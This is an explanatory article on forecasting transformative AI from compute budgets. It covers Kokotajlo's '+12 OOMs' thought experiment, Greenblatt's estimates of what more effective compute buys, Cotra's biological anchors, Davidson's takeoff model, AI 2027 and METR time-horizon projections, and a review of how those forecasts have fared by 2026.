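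**Crystal Nights** would rerun evolution in a simulated world, in case intelligence needs some ingredient that nobody has discovered. Kokotajlo used an estimate of evolution's compute from the forecaster Ajeya Cotra, who estimated that the animals alive at any one time together performed about 10²⁵ FLOP per second, or about 3 × 10⁴¹ FLOP over a billion years. To fit the larger compute budget, the project would have to be at least a million times more efficient than evolution.

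Kokotajlo thought starting with large-brained land animals might save one or two OOMs. The other savings would come from making big brains easy to maintain, raising mutation rates, and placing devices around the world that give out food when an animal solves a puzzle. He gave no figures for these, yet they would have to save the remaining four or five OOMs. Cotra's estimate also covers only the animals' nervous systems, so simulating the physical world would take additional compute. Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman had earlier estimated a range of 10³⁸ to 10⁵¹ FLOP, and at the upper end no plausible set of shortcuts would be enough.

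**Skunkworks** would automate engineering. Each simulation of a design would use a million times more compute than today's, and an evolutionary search would test 1,000 variations over 1,000 generations. The antennas NASA flew on its ST5 mission are a small precedent. A pair designed by evolutionary search reached 93% efficiency, compared with 38% for a contractor's pair, and each evolved antenna took about three person-months instead of five. But a commenter who works in aerospace replied that engineers often lack good experimental data, for instance on how propellant sloshes in zero gravity, and more computation doesn't provide it.

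**Neuromorph** would scan a human brain, simulate something resembling the scan, and fill in the unknown details at random. Simulating one neuron in detail takes 1.2 million FLOP per second, so a whole brain takes about 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, or 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a simulated year. Running 100,000 brains for a simulated year in each of 100,000 generations would take 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP.

The AI researcher Rohin Shah asked why nobody had already done Neuromorph with the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has only 302 neurons. Simulating 100 worms for a day in each of 100 generations would take 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP and cost about $3. Kokotajlo answered that a worm's genes may specify each neuron individually, while a human brain has far too many neurons for that. He also wanted a system that worked, whether or not it copied the brain faithfully. Shah expected that unforeseen details would make the project fail,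 and that searching over them all would use up the budget. Kokotajlo considered Neuromorph the least likely of the five to succeed, but still gave it more than a 50% chance.

| Project | Kokotajlo's cost (FLOP) | Recalculated cost (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| OmegaStar, games only | 10³⁴ | 3 × 10³⁴ |
| Amp(GPT-7), training | 10³⁴ | 6 × 10³⁴ |
| Amp(GPT-7), search | 10³⁵ | 5 × 10³⁴ at one token per call; 5 × 10³⁷ at 1,000 |
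| Crystal Nights | 10⁴¹ before savings | 3 × 10⁴¹ before savings |
| Skunkworks | 10¹² times a current search step | Depends on the design |
| Neuromorph | 10³⁵ | 3 × 10³⁴ |

Most of these corrections are small for a budget of this size, but the search in Amp(GPT-7) would have to shrink by a factor of more than a thousand, and Crystal Nights depends on savings that nobody has demonstrated.

### Why Kokotajlo answered 90%

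Kokotajlo put the chance that this imaginary world would have had transformative AI by the end of 2020 at 90%. This was his estimate of how likely 10³⁵ FLOP would be to suffice with 2020's methods. His own reasoning pointed to 99%, but he lowered the figure to allow for things he had missed and for people who disagreed. He thought all five projects were likely to produce something transformative, and he could hardly think of a plausible way for all of them to fail.

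Having five projects makes the argument much stronger if their chances of success are independent. Each would then need only a 37% chance of success to give a 90% chance that at least one succeeds (1 − 0.63⁵). But OmegaStar and GPT-7 both depend on neural networks continuing to gain abilities as they grow, so if one failed, the other probably would too. After discussing the question with sceptics, Kokotajlo lowered his answer to 80%. He now gave some weight to the possibilities that scaling laws would break down and that transformative work would require training on very long tasks, which takes far more compute.

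Starting with the budget helps forecasters avoid a mistake they can make when they start with a technology, which is to treat the compute one method needs as an estimate of what intelligence requires. Rerunning evolution would take around 10⁴¹ FLOP, but an engineer with that much compute would probably find a better use for it than simulating a billion years of mostly tiny animals. The figure is therefore closer to an upper limit on what intelligence requires than to an estimate. One reviewer on LessWrong, the forum where Kokotajlo published the exercise, thought its main contribution was to ask what a given budget could build instead of how much compute a technology needs.

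The answer also gives one point on a *required-compute distribution*, which assigns probabilities to the amounts of compute a given capability might require. Kokotajlo put 90% of the probability at or below 10³⁵ FLOP, while Cotra's 2020 forecast put only about 50% there. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), the headline date of Cotra's forecast was about twenty years too late.

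### Large inputs, unknown results

The same reviewer found the five projects much less convincing than the question. Kokotajlo describes how much compute goes into each project but mostly leaves readers to imagine what it would produce. For Skunkworks, he essentially just suggests that a trillion times more compute would be useful for engineering simulations. That is probably true, but it doesn't show that anyone would invent something transformative.

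Amp(GPT-7) has the same gap. The reviewer noted that researchers could already run a smaller version with GPT-3, using about 1,600 bureaucracies over 1,600 generations and 10,000 calls for each. At one token per call, this would take less than a tenth of GPT-3's training compute, but nobody seemed to expect remarkable results. If 1,600 generations are too few, a reader can't tell whether 50,000 are enough.

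*Review of Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute*, by three alignment researchers who were trying out a form of peer review, makes a milder version of this criticism. The reviewers found the projects worrying and broadly accepted Kokotajlo's conclusion. But they thought he had left too much of the argument in his references, so that some projects seemed to rest only on the claim that a large enough model with enough data would become transformative.

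Kokotajlo accepted that he hadn't argued for the results. He cited lack of space and reluctance to publish a persuasive recipe for dangerous AI, and he had hoped critics would explain why particular designs would fail. He mainly wanted to isolate the disagreement that most affected people's forecasts. He later sketched the missing argument, which was that forecasters could extend existing scaling trends to models of this size and could also expect new abilities to appear with scale, as learning a task from a few examples already had.

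This reply supports GPT-7 more than the others, because by 2021 researchers had measured a trend in language models that they could extend, though it tracked loss rather than useful work. Crystal Nights and Neuromorph had no comparable trend, so confidence in them rests almost entirely on intuition.

A commenter on the review objected that OmegaStar would need several orders of magnitude more compute, because a game of StarCraft takes thousands of actions, while taking power in the real world might take billions, with far more to perceive at each step. Kokotajlo expected skills learned in many shorter games to carry over to longer plans, and he thought an AI that was good at persuading people could have enormous effects without controlling robots.

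### Does the answer apply to smaller budgets?

Nobody planning for the next decade will have 10³⁵ FLOP, so *Review of Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* doubts that the exercise should shorten anyone's forecast. It argues that showing a project is possible with a trillion dollars doesn't show that it is possible with a million.

Kokotajlo replied that ruling out very high requirements makes the lower ones more likely. Suppose a forecaster starts with a 20% probability that transformative AI needs up to 6 more orders of magnitude of compute, 30% that it needs 7 to 12, and 50% that it needs more than 12. After considering the five projects, the forecaster lowers the 50% to 20%. If the other two figures rise in proportion, they become 32% and 48%.

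Another participant in the discussion used a game to show why they need not rise in proportion. You score 1 if a gold coin lands heads. If it lands tails, a silver coin decides whether you score 2 (heads) or 3 (tails). Learning that the silver coin landed heads rules out a score of 3 and moves all of its probability to 2, so the chance of scoring 1 is still 50%. Similarly, 6 OOMs might be enough only if AI turned out to scale surprisingly well, and the five projects provide little evidence about that.

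Kokotajlo conceded the general point but argued that the distribution should still be fairly smooth. Someone who puts 80% on 12 orders of magnitude being enough should put at least 50% on 9 and perhaps 25% on 6. Being much more confident in 11 orders of magnitude than in 13 would require knowledge that nobody has.

The coin example is correct, and Kokotajlo's argument for smoothness is reasonable. In the example with three ranges, the probability for 6 OOMs should probably be between 20% and 32%. That is enough to change a forecast, but a company couldn't use it to predict what its next thousandfold increase in compute would make possible.

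### What far smaller budgets have achieved

By late 2026, developers had used only a small part of the imagined trillionfold increase. GPT-6 Astra took about 3,000 times as much compute as GPT-3, or 3.5 orders of magnitude more. Yet according to OpenAI's introductory page, *GPT-6 Astra*, the model scores 98% on the hardest tier of the FrontierMath benchmark and has helped solve long-open mathematical problems.

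Amp(GPT-7) comes closest to what developers went on to build. Kokotajlo described a language model that could split a vague question into smaller ones, make plans, search the web, click through pages, check facts, write its own functions, and keep notes while working towards a goal. This describes AI agents in 2026 well, but he had allowed the model about 100 million times more training compute than GPT-6 Astra used.

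He had also cited a prediction that near-optimal performance on the tests in GPT-3's original paper would take 10,000 times as many parameters and 10,000 times as much training, or 10⁸ times the compute. GPT-6 Astra solves much harder problems with 3,000 times the compute.

Kokotajlo asked what could be built with the methods of 2020, so the comparison also has to account for better methods since then. Over the 6.3 years between GPT-3 and GPT-6 Astra, efficiency gains of 2.8× to 6× a year compound to a factor between about 660 and 80,000. With 2020's methods, GPT-6 Astra would therefore have taken between 6 × 10²⁹ and 8 × 10³¹ FLOP. That is still at least 1,000 times less than Kokotajlo's budget of 10³⁵ FLOP, so he seems to have been right that it was generous. However, the conversion is rough, and some of the new methods might not be equivalent to using 2020's methods with more compute.

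Kokotajlo's question is still open, because no AI has been transformative so far. By the conversion above, developers have already passed the equivalent of 6 extra OOMs, which he thought had a substantial chance of being enough for transformative AI. This is only slight evidence against the most optimistic part of his distribution, because GPT-6 Astra is a few months old and even a transformative technology takes time to spread.

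Kokotajlo now expects a major step with far less compute. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), a forecast he co-wrote, predicts that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027. It defines this roughly as the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI. Even if the largest training run keeps growing 5× a year, it will still be below 10²⁸ FLOP at the end of 2027, seven OOMs less than the imaginary budget.

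These results are much less informative about the other projects. Developers put most of their compute into language models, so GPT-6 Astra's success is no evidence that simulated evolution or a randomly completed brain would work.

### Turning effective compute into copies, speed and skill

Ryan Greenblatt tried to describe the output more exactly in *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, from the AI safety organization Redwood Research. He starts at the point where AI can do all of an AI company's research and asks what each further order of magnitude (OOM) of effective compute would add. His median guess is that the company would gain 6 OOMs in the first year, about as much as in five years at the earlier rate.

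A developer can use better algorithms to run more copies of a model, to run them faster, or to make each one more capable. Greenblatt suggests one possible combination for each OOM:

- 3 times as many copies
- 1.25 times the speed
- about 1.2 standard deviations (SDs) more skill

An SD measures how much skill varies within a profession. If skill follows a bell curve, someone 1 SD above the median is better than 84% of the profession, and someone 2 SDs above is better than 98%.

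Greenblatt's example starts with 20,000 copies of an AI that work 50 times as fast as a human. He gets 50 by multiplying 3 for working without breaks, 5 for raw speed, 2 for better coordination and 2 for switching between fast and slow models, then rounding down. Each copy is about as good as the tenth-best human AI researcher, which he puts at half a standard deviation below the best. In other research fields, each copy is about 1 standard deviation below the best human.

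| | At the start | Change over six OOMs | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies | 20,000 | 3⁶ = 729× | 15 million |
| Speed compared with a human | 50× | 1.25⁶ = 3.8× | 190× |
| Total work, in human researchers | 1 million | 2,800× | 2.8 billion |
| Skill compared with the best human | 0.5–1 SD below | 6 × 1.2 = 7.2 SDs | 6.2–6.7 SDs above |

Greenblatt rounds these figures to 20 million copies running at 200 times human speed, equivalent to 4 billion workers, with skill about 6 SDs above the best human. The rounding adds more than a billion workers, but this matters much less than the uncertainty about skill.

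In a profession of 2 million people, the best person is about 5 standard deviations (SDs) above the median. The AI researchers would be about 11 SDs above it. On a bell curve, roughly one person in 5 × 10²⁷ would be that good, and Greenblatt suspects that the limit of human ability is between 7 and 9 SDs. Above that limit, an SD figure extends the trend but no longer compares the AI researchers to any possible person.

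#### The evidence for 1.2 standard deviations

Greenblatt puts his skill figure at a little above 1 SD, "with huge error bars". He draws on four comparisons, and the last column of the table shows what each would imply for the six-OOM example.

| Comparison | SDs per OOM | SDs over six OOMs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on human exams | 0.3–1.9 | 2–11 |
| OpenAI's o1-preview, o1 and o3 in programming and mathematics contests | About 1 | About 6 |
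| AlphaGo Zero at different points in training | 2–4 | 12–24 |
| Human brain size and IQ | 2–6 | 12–36 |

Greenblatt estimates that GPT-4 had 10 to 30 times as much effective compute as GPT-3.5. It scored 0.5 standard deviations higher on the SAT, 1.2 higher on the law school admission test and 1.9 higher on advanced-placement calculus, so the estimated gain from the extra compute depends on the exam. Scores near the maximum also understate the improvement. OpenAI has said that its reasoning model o3 used ten times as much compute as o1, but the compute gap between o1-preview and o1 is Greenblatt's guess.

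Between the 15th and 40th hours of training, one version of AlphaGo Zero rose from about the level of the thousandth-best human to slightly better than the best. It gained perhaps 1.9 standard deviations with 2.7 times the compute, or more than 4 standard deviations per tenfold increase in compute. But comparing two points in the same run can exaggerate progress, and Greenblatt notes that Go programs took longer than this to pass through the human range.

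The brain comparison is the least directly related to AI. People whose brains are 1 SD larger, or about 12% by volume, have IQs about 0.3 SDs higher on average. A tenfold increase in size is about 20 successive increases of 12%, so if compute is proportional to brain size, one OOM of compute corresponds to a gain of about 6 SDs. If a tenfold larger model also trains on ten times as much data, it takes two OOMs of compute, and the gain falls to 3 SDs per OOM. Age and genes can affect both brain size and IQ, so size may not cause all of the correlation.

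The exams and contests deserve the most weight because they compare recent AI models. They support a figure of about 1 standard deviation per order of magnitude for models that were mostly still within the human range. But none of them measures research skill, and Greenblatt applies the figure to AI that has already matched the best researchers.

Greenblatt also tries a method that doesn't use effective compute. Suppose AI took two years to get from the level of a company's median researcher to that of its best few, a gap of about 3 SDs. Five years' worth of progress would then add 2.5 such gaps, or 7.5 SDs. This is close to the 7.2 in the main example, but the agreement is weak evidence because he assumed both the two years and the five. Once AI had crossed that gap, developers could measure how long it took.

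Forecasters can already begin to estimate how much AI speeds up research. According to Lifland and colleagues, METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3× to 3×. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Greenblatt puts the ordinary rate at about 1.2 orders of magnitude (OOMs) of effective compute a year, so a doubling would mean 2.4 OOMs a year. His 6 OOMs would require another large acceleration after AI takes over the remaining research.

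#### Skill by rank

Greenblatt also offers a version based on rank, which is easier to picture. Moving from the thousandth-best software engineer to the hundredth-best is a tenfold improvement in rank, and each tenfold increase in effective compute brings a twentyfold improvement. After an AI passes the best human, another tenfold improvement would make it as good as the best person from ten Earths.

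Six orders of magnitude improve an AI's rank by a factor of 20⁶, or 64 million. An AI that started as the tenth-best AI researcher would roughly match the best person from 6 million Earths, which Greenblatt rounds to about 10 million. On a bell curve for a profession of 2 million, that is only about 2.5 standard deviations above the best human on our Earth. The version based on standard deviations puts the same AI 6 standard deviations above the best human, which would take more than 10²¹ Earths to match.

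The two versions differ so much because, on a bell curve, each additional SD of skill improves a person's rank by a larger factor than the one before. The factor is about three near the median, but about 110 between 4 and 5 SDs above it.

Beyond the human range, Greenblatt prefers to measure AI progress in standard deviations rather than rank, based on Go. He expects that the best Go program trainable with 10²⁵ FLOP would easily beat the best player from a billion Earths, although it might be only 3 orders of magnitude past the human level. If rank improved twentyfold with each order of magnitude, the program would only match the best player from 8,000 Earths. For AI close to the level of top humans, he thinks rank may be the better guide, because using standard deviations implies faster progress through that range than he expects.

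Go may be a misleading model for research. A Go program can play millions of games against itself and find out immediately who won, whereas many research questions need slow experiments. Extra skill might also bring smaller returns in some fields than in others. Greenblatt expects extra skill to remain valuable for a while in AI research, where the best people get much more out of a given amount of compute than the median researcher. But he thinks the returns could fall sharply a little beyond the human range, even in fields where nobody has seen them fall yet.

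## From required compute to dates and scenarios

An estimate of how much compute a capability requires becomes a date only when a forecaster adds a path for effective compute. Let *G*(*C*) be the share of a required-compute distribution at or below *C* FLOP, and *E*(*t*) the effective compute of the largest run in year *t*, both in terms of the methods of one base year. Then:

probability by year *t* = *G*(*E*(*t*))

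The probability for a single year is the difference between the cumulative probabilities at its start and end. If the largest run grows from 10³⁰ to 10³¹ FLOP during a year, and the distribution puts 25% at or below the first figure and 33% at or below the second, the probability for that year is 8%. This is the probability that somebody could first afford the required run in that year. Designing the run, training the model and putting it to use would take more time.

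### Biological anchors

*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) applied this method to transformative AI. Nobody could measure how much compute such a system would need, so Cotra made six guesses based on biology and gave each a probability.

Three of the six concern neural networks that perform about 10¹⁶ FLOP for each second of experience, ten times her central estimate for the human brain. The formula for training one is:

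training compute = *F* × *H* × *K* × *N*^α

*F* is the FLOP per second of experience and *N* is the number of parameters, which she put at around 3 × 10¹⁴. *H* is the horizon length, roughly how many seconds of experience it takes to show whether the model did well. *K* × *N*^α is the number of such horizons in training, with α near 0.8.

Cotra called the horizon length her biggest source of uncertainty. She considered anything from one second to several years plausible, and a year contains 3.2 × 10⁷ seconds, so it can change the compute estimate by more than seven orders of magnitude. Her median estimates for the three network hypotheses therefore range from about 10³¹ to 10³⁸ FLOP.

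| Hypothesis | Assumption about training | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | About 1,000 times the compute a brain performs while a person grows up | 5% | 5% |
| Short horizon | Feedback within seconds or minutes | 20% | 25% |
| Genome | About as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10% | 35% |
| Medium horizon | Feedback after hours or days | 30% | 65% |
| Long horizon | Feedback after months or years | 15% | 80% |
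| Evolution | About as much compute as animal evolution, 10⁴¹ FLOP | 10% | 90% |
| None of these | More than evolution | 10% | 100% |

The running total passes 50% within the medium-horizon hypothesis, and the combined median is near 10³⁵ FLOP, the budget Kokotajlo chose for his thought experiment. Cotra said in the AXRP podcast episode *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021) that the whole distribution spans about 22 orders of magnitude.

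She also cut some probability at the low end. She reasoned that if a training run the size of AlphaStar's could produce a model that transforms the economy, some company would probably have trained one already. She therefore ruled out anything below 10²³ FLOP and discounted the range from there to 10²⁷. This removed about 30% of the probability under the lifetime hypothesis and about 10% under the short-horizon hypothesis.

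Cotra projected compute over time by multiplying spending, hardware performance per dollar and algorithmic efficiency. *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model* reports that she assumed spending on the largest run would be $1 billion in 2025, double every two years until 2040 and then level off at 1% of the largest economy's GDP. She also assumed that hardware and algorithms would each double in efficiency about every two and a half years. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, the result was a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

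#### Why 80% instead of 50% saves ten years

Kokotajlo calculated in *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* that someone who thinks there is an 80% chance that 10³⁵ FLOP is enough for transformative AI, rather than Cotra's 50%, should expect it about ten years earlier. A simplified version of Cotra's model shows why.

1. Between 2025 and 2040, spending adds 0.15 OOMs a year, hardware 0.12 and algorithms 0.12, for a total of 0.39. After 2040, spending grows only 3% a year and the total falls to about 0.25.
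2. Suppose the 80% lies evenly between 10²⁷ and 10³⁵ FLOP, or ten percentage points per OOM. The 50% mark is then at 10³², three OOMs below Cotra's.
3. If effective compute reaches 10³⁵ in 2050, it stands at 10³²·⁵ in 2040. The remaining half an OOM takes it back another 1.3 years, so the new median is around 2039.

The gap is so long because Cotra projects that compute will barely be growing by the 2040s. At 1.2 OOMs a year, which Greenblatt treats as the normal recent rate, the same three OOMs would take two and a half years. Disagreement about required compute therefore shifts the date much less when compute is growing quickly.

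In 2022, Cotra moved her own median to about 2040, mainly because she had lowered her threshold for AI's abilities. She had pictured AI that could do almost any remote worker's job, but now thought that automating most of AI research would be enough, since that would quickly lead to AI that could do the other jobs.

### An even spread over nine orders of magnitude

A forecaster who distrusts all the anchors can simply assume that transformative AI requires between zero and nine OOMs more effective compute than the largest run so far, with every OOM equally likely. Each OOM then has a one-ninth probability, about 11%, and the chance that transformative AI arrives in a given year is the number of OOMs gained that year divided by nine.

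| Growth in effective compute | OOMs a year | Probability a year | Years until 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16× | 1.2 | 13% | 3.8 |
| 10× | 1.0 | 11% | 4.5 |
| 5× | 0.7 | 8% | 6.4 |
| 2.5× | 0.4 | 4% | 11 |

The second row matches the estimate of Genewein and colleagues, who multiply 1.5× a year from better hardware, 2.5× from investment and 3× from algorithms, then round down. The last two rows come from a 2023 forecast in which human investment alone raises effective compute by 0.7 OOMs a year at first. The rate falls to 0.4 OOMs a year once the largest run can no longer use a growing share of the world's chips.

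A slowdown matters so much because it changes the probability that transformative AI arrives in each later year. Suppose compute grows by 1.2 OOMs a year for four years, then by 0.4. The fast years cover 4.8 of the forecast's 9 OOMs and 53% of the probability. The remaining 4.2 OOMs take ten and a half years instead of three and a half. The forecaster therefore sees a high chance of transformative AI soon, but a long wait if it doesn't arrive during the fast years.

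Cotra's 2022 forecast had this shape. She gave a 15% chance by 2030, 35% by 2036, 50% by 2040 and 60% by 2050. Her probability therefore rises by almost four percentage points a year from 2036 to 2040, but by only one point a year in the 2040s. She explained that spending could not keep growing at the pace of a boom. Readers objected that she could not know the boom would end around 2040, and that uncertainty about when it ends should make the drop more gradual. They were right, and the same objection applies to the four-year example above.

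The probabilities in the table also depend on the width of the range, and would all halve if it were eighteen OOMs wide. They are shares of the original probability, so they understate the chance of success in a later year if earlier years have passed without it. After four and a half OOMs without transformative AI, only half the range remains, and another year at 1.2 OOMs has a 27% chance of success. There is also no particular reason to treat the OOMs as equally likely. Someone who thinks current models are nearly good enough should put more weight on the first few, which makes a slowdown in the 2030s matter less.

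The biggest simplification may be treating the growth rate as independent of everything else. If algorithms improve partly because developers have more compute for experiments, slower growth in compute also slows algorithmic progress. If AI starts doing the research, growth could speed up just as compute approaches the required level.

### Models in which AI speeds up its own development

Tom Davidson built this second effect into a 2023 model for Open Philanthropy, where Cotra had also worked. He kept her distribution of required compute but also asked how long AI would take to go from doing 20% of the cognitive tasks in the economy, weighted by their value in 2020, to doing all of them.

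Davidson's most important input is how much more effective compute the second kind of AI needs than the first. His best guess is four OOMs, with anything from one to eight possible. GPT-3 used about 300 times as much compute as GPT-2, and he guessed that two more improvements of that size might be enough, which gives five OOMs. Comparisons of brain size and intelligence suggested two. If the last tasks required training on month-long projects while the first needed only seconds of feedback, the gap would be more than five OOMs.

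The feedback works through automation. If AI takes over a share *x* of tasks, people can concentrate on the rest, which multiplies output by 1/(1 − *x*). AI can also do far more of the automated tasks than people did, but the tasks that still need people limit how much this raises total output. With Davidson's guess about the strength of that bottleneck, automation multiplies output by at most 1/(1 − *x*)³. Automating half of all tasks therefore multiplies output by between two and eight. The same formula applies to research on chips and algorithms, so each gain in effective compute leads to more automation, which brings the next gain sooner.

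| Version of the calculation | Years from 20% to 100% |
|---|---|
| Simple arithmetic, no automation | 8 |
| Full model, no automation | 12 |
| Full model with automation | 5 |
| Median after varying all the inputs | 3 |

The range around the last figure is wide, with a 10% chance of less than ten months and a 10% chance of more than twelve years. The size of the gap matters because a developer could cross a small one just by giving a single run a larger share of existing chips.

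Davidson's median date for AI that can do all cognitive tasks was 2043, ten years earlier than the date he attributes to Cotra's model. He credits about six of those years to early AI systems speeding up progress and two to faster growth in spending. He warned that a more optimistic assumption about algorithms would make the date another two to five years earlier. The model leaves out data as an input and mostly leaves out delays in deployment, two of the more likely causes of a slower outcome.

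GATE, an economic model from Epoch AI in 2025, adds investors to the feedback loop. As effective compute grows, AI automates more tasks and the economy produces more. Investors who foresee this put more money into chips and research, which raises effective compute again. The model projects investment, automation and economic growth over time, and the results depend heavily on how far ahead investors look and how much it costs to expand quickly. GATE derives spending growth from the returns on investment, whereas Davidson's model mostly assumes it. This makes GATE more useful for estimating what level of investment would be rational than for predicting how much cautious investors will spend.

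#### AI 2027 and its successors

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and others published in April 2025, describes AI taking over AI research during 2027. Its hardware forecast comes from *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), which assumes that chips become 1.35× more efficient each year and that factories make 1.65× more of them, limited by packaging and memory. The world's stock therefore grows about 2.25× a year, from 10 million H100-equivalents in March 2025 to 100 million at the end of 2027. Dean also expects the leading company's share to quadruple, giving it 15–20 million H100-equivalents, about 40 times its compute in 2024.

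In the scenario, AI speeds up its own development mainly by doing research, and hardly at all by improving hardware. Dean assumed that, with AI-assisted chip design, the average chip in 2027 would be 2.4 times as efficient as an H100, compared with 2.2 times on the existing trend. By the end of 2027 the leading company uses 6% of its compute to run about a million AI researchers at 50 times human speed, and another 35% to run their experiments. The assumption about market share matters more than any detail of chip design, because without it the company's compute would grow only tenfold.

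So far this forecast is holding up well. Dean expected 18 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and Epoch AI counted more than 15 million in January 2026. To reach 100 million by the end of 2027, the total would have to grow about 2.6× a year, close to the current growth in chip sales. Dean's forecast about bottlenecks has been less accurate. He thought a wafer shortage very unlikely before 2028, but by March 2026 Patel had reported that TSMC had little capacity left for AI chips to take over.

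The dates for the scenario's milestones now come from a separate model. The first milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI so useful for programming that the leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using it. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) describe three ways to estimate the effective compute this milestone requires. One extrapolates the length of the tasks that AI can complete, and another extrapolates AI companies' revenue. The method they favour extrapolates coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers.

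For the three inputs to the simple version of the uplift method, Kokotajlo's central estimates are that uplift was 2× in August 2026, that the excess over 1× doubles every five months, and that an Automated Coder corresponds to 20×. The excess therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the Automated Coder would arrive in May 2028. If the excess doubles every three and a half months instead, the date is November 2027.

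The doubling time is hard to estimate. Surveys of Anthropic's employees suggested that uplift rose from 1.25× to 4× in seven months, which would mean a doubling every two months. But the first figure is the median among some of the heaviest users of Anthropic's coding tool and the second is an average from a different survey, so they aren't strictly comparable. Employees may also overestimate how much AI helps them. A METR study measured a speed-up of only 1.04× to 1.2×, though METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part.

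In the full model, AI's contribution to research also makes effective compute grow faster, so uplift accelerates as the milestone approaches. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, added the time it takes to train each new AI model, and very fast takeoffs became less likely. All three methods gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo found striking. The agreement is some evidence for those dates, but the same few people chose the parameters for all three methods, and they acknowledge that they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views.

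### What a compute slowdown would do to task length

METR's *time horizon* measures AI by the length of the software tasks it can complete. A 50% time horizon of one hour means the AI succeeds half the time on tasks that take human professionals an hour. From 2019 to 2025, the 50% time horizon doubled about every seven months, while compute grew steadily. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) examines how slower compute growth would affect the time horizon trend.

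Their argument has four steps.

1. The time horizon *Y* depends on effective training compute, so *Y* = *F*(*A* × *C*), where *A* is algorithmic efficiency and *C* is training compute.
2. Developers improve algorithms by running experiments. The yearly gain in *A* is proportional to *A*^(1−β) × *X*^λ, where *X* is the compute for experiments, β reflects how quickly new ideas become harder to find, and λ is the return on more experiments.
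3. When *X* grows steadily, the growth rate of *A* settles at λ/β times the growth rate of *X*.
4. If training and experiments each take a fixed share of a company's research compute, the growth rate of the time horizon is a constant multiple of the growth rate of that compute.

Halving the growth rate of compute, for instance from 4× to 2× a year, would then double the time horizon's doubling time from 7 to 14 months. The effect is stronger than in the even-spread calculation where algorithmic progress is independent of compute, because here the slowdown affects algorithms as well as training.

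The delay is also longer for more distant milestones. Suppose AI starts at a time horizon of one working day and compute growth halves after 18 months. A working month is 4.4 doublings away, so AI reaches it after 43 months instead of the 31 it would take without the slowdown, a delay of about one year. A working year is 8 doublings away and takes 94 months instead of 56, a delay of more than three years.

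Whitfill and colleagues applied their formula to OpenAI's spending projections, in which compute keeps to its earlier trend until about 2028 and then grows more slowly. AI would reach a 50% time horizon of one month in 2033, compared with 2029 if the old trend continued. At 80% reliability, the delay would be seven years, because AI reaches the milestone later and more of the progress has to happen during the slow period.

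As a check, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. On logarithmic scales, time horizon rose roughly linearly with training compute over about four orders of magnitude, with a similar slope in both families. A single slope explained 91% of the variation that remained after allowing for differences between models and tests. But time horizon levelled off at the highest levels of compute. Correcting for the larger Llama models' shortage of training data removed some of this flattening, and the researchers don't treat the test as decisive.

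The most doubtful assumption is that compute limits research and labour doesn't. It rules out the feedback in Davidson's model, where AI researchers could keep improving algorithms even if compute stalled. METR's estimate of an AI-driven acceleration at Anthropic is evidence against the assumption, while Google DeepMind's finding of no significant acceleration in its own research supports it. The projected slowdown hasn't begun, so nobody can check the predicted delays yet. They seem reasonable if AI doesn't take over much of the research, but too long if it does.

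### How the forecasts have fared

Cotra was roughly right about spending. If H100s ran at 40% of their peak speed, training Grok 4 would take about 350 million H100-hours. At $2 an hour, that would cost $700 million, compared with the $1 billion she forecast for 2025. She had also expected scaling to keep working when many people doubted it.

Cotra's large error was in her estimate of algorithmic progress. Astral Codex Ten reports a comparison by John Crox in which Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow 3.6× a year, while Epoch AI's data show 10.7×. They expected algorithms to improve about 30% a year, but the measured rate was 200%. Over five years, the gap in effective compute compounds to a factor of about 230, or 2.4 orders of magnitude.

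Cotra had relied mainly on a study of image classifiers, in which the compute needed for a fixed result halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI because researchers could not optimize for it directly. Progress at the frontier was faster, with a measured halving time of about eight months. She had warned that the halving time was the part of the model she had researched least, but she gave it a single value instead of a range, so the final forecast did not show how much it depended on that value. The forecast gave less than a 10% chance of transformative AI arriving as early as today's typical median date.

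When Crox put Epoch AI's figures into Davidson's model, the predicted date moved from 2043 to 2030. This is a useful test of how sensitive the model is to its inputs, but it doesn't show that the corrected model is right, because 2030 hasn't arrived and the model's required compute is still a guess.

Forecasting tournaments haven't done obviously better. The Forecasting Research Institute and Rose Hadshar compared Cotra's inputs with the answers of 169 forecasters in a 2022 tournament. *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model* found the forecasters' predictions of compute prices for 2024 and 2030 so far off that it gave little weight to their longer-range ones. Forecasts of AI capabilities from the same era tended to be too low. By 2022, models had scored higher than forecasters expected on MMLU and on MATH, a test of competition mathematics.

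*AI 2027* erred in the other direction, though by less. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, estimated that measurable progress had reached about 65% of the pace in the scenario, and later revised this to about 75%. By August 2026 their range was 70–90%. The scenario's account of coding automation in early 2026 was close. Its prediction that China would consolidate its AI companies into one national effort by mid-2026 appears to have been wrong, and so was its forecast of how much attention the public would pay to AI. Lifland and Kokotajlo were grading their own scenario, but its predictions were specific enough for others to check.

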